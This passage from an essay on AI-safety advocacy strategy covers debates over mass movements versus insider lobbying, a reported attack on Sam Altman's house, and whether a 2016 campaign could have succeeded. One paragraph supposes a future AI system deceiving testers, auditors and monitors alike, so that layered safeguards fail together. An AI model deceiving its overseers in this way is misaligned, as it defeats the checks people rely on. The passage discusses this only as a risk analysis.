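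Like earlier warnings, Coxon's did not say what anyone should do about the danger, as Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. Two weeks later, Miotti (2026) offered an answer in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Unlike in March 2023, worried voters at least had bills to support.

### Leicht's warning

The policy writer Anton Leicht has argued since 2025 that the field should not try to build a mass movement. He told Transformer that its strongest assets are the credibility of its experts and a public that vaguely favours regulation, and he worries that a clumsy campaign could lose both. To attract a crowd, organisers have to take up popular causes such as stopping data centres or protecting children online. Those causes may make poor policy, and negotiators finalising a law might keep the popular demands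 and drop the ones about extinction. He also expects opponents to associate sober researchers with protesters who look like cranks.

The events of 2026 give him some support. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the call for December's march in London, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction. It offers trade unionists and climate activists their own sections of the march.

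But a broad coalition can also stay focused on AI risk. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on October 20 and prominently quoted a statement that AI could kill all humans. It named 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a kind of alliance the safety network had never built.

Violence is the most serious form of Leicht's worry. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired John Sherman as director of public engagement. It parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman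 said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

Researchers disagree about how much extremists hurt a cause. A movement's most extreme members can lead others to treat its moderates better or worse, which is called the radical flank effect. Social Change Lab found that Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, annoyed the public but drew attention to home insulation, and that moderate groups then made progress. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the lab's report on AI, told Transformer that violence can bring a whole movement down. Tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI five months after the attack on Altman's house, although the attack may have kept others away.

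Leicht's alternative also has a weakness, because keeping quiet did not keep the network out of party politics. Trump's officials attacked effective altruism anyway. Experts also lack industry's money to reward or punish legislators. Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund for candidates who favour AI, says it has raised $140 million, and experts have no comparable sum.

### The case for unseen work

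A co-founder of CeSIA, the French group that works mainly through private memos, has made the fullest recent case for working as an insider. In France, the president and a few advisers decide most questions about AI, so briefing two or three of them well may achieve more than winning over the whole parliament. International bodies work in a similar way, because there is no world parliament to lobby. Senior officials generally cannot sign public statements, but they can add a question about whistleblowers to an international questionnaire that AI companies answer publicly. Small measures like this can pass while campaigners are still demanding a moratorium.

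The co-founder once wrote that the public has no power, but has since withdrawn the claim. Several governments put child safety at the top of their AI agenda mainly because voters care about it, though experts did not rank it first. Even people who never address the public can use public opinion, by showing advisers that a proposal is politically safe. CeSIA does this with a poll it commissioned, in which French supporters of firm limits on AI outnumbered opponents by nine to one.

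The deeper disagreement is about whether modest measures can together provide enough protection. Suppose a country has four safeguards against a dangerous AI system, such as testing, audits, monitoring and incident reports, and each fails one time in five. If the failures are independent, all four fail at once only 0.16% of the time. But a system clever enough to deceive the testers might deceive the auditors and monitors in the same way, and then all four could fail at once as often as one time in five. Insiders mostly expect a figure closer to 0.16%, so each new safeguard seems worth years of work to them. Campaigners for a ban fear that the safeguards would fail together, and conclude that only stopping development would help.

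Nobody has good evidence about how future systems would behave. If people cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth, that is a reason to fund both kinds of work, especially since Spira and other campaigners have combined them before.

### Could a campaign have worked in 2016?

A strict law or treaty was almost certainly out of reach in 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a fair comparison because it began in 2013 and also opposed a kind of AI that few people had seen. It had a simple message, experienced organisers and, from 2015, the support of thousands of AI researchers. Ten years after it started, 152 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, but there was still no treaty banning them. Britain's campaign against the slave trade took 20 years to win its first major law, even though witnesses could describe the wrong it opposed, and a campaign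 begun in 2016 would not reach the same point until 2036 at that pace.

A more modest campaign could have left the field better prepared. By September 2026, PauseAI UK had existed for three years, giving frightened people a group to join and journalists someone to call. Almost nothing like it existed in March 2023. A few organisers, a draft bill and a list of sympathetic legislators would have cost little to maintain while the public was uninterested. But they might also have brought the early ridicule and bad regulation that Karnofsky feared, and both possibilities are equally hard to test.

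In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 82% of Americans said that AI and robots needed careful management. To judge whether a campaign could have used that concern, we would also need to know how many people raised the subject unprompted or would have changed their vote over it.

ControlAI could gather better evidence now by randomly dividing Canada's legislators into two halves and approaching one half first. If 15% of that half came to support its statement, compared with 5% of the others, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Briefings would probably have been no more persuasive in 2016, when briefers had no chatbots or rogue agents to talk about.

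The value of preparation is easier to study, because the same alarming news reached many countries in September 2026. Some already had campaign groups and legislators who had been briefed, and others had neither. Researchers could follow what each parliament did over the next year or two, but they would need to account for the possibility that campaigners may have started in the countries where legislators were most receptive.
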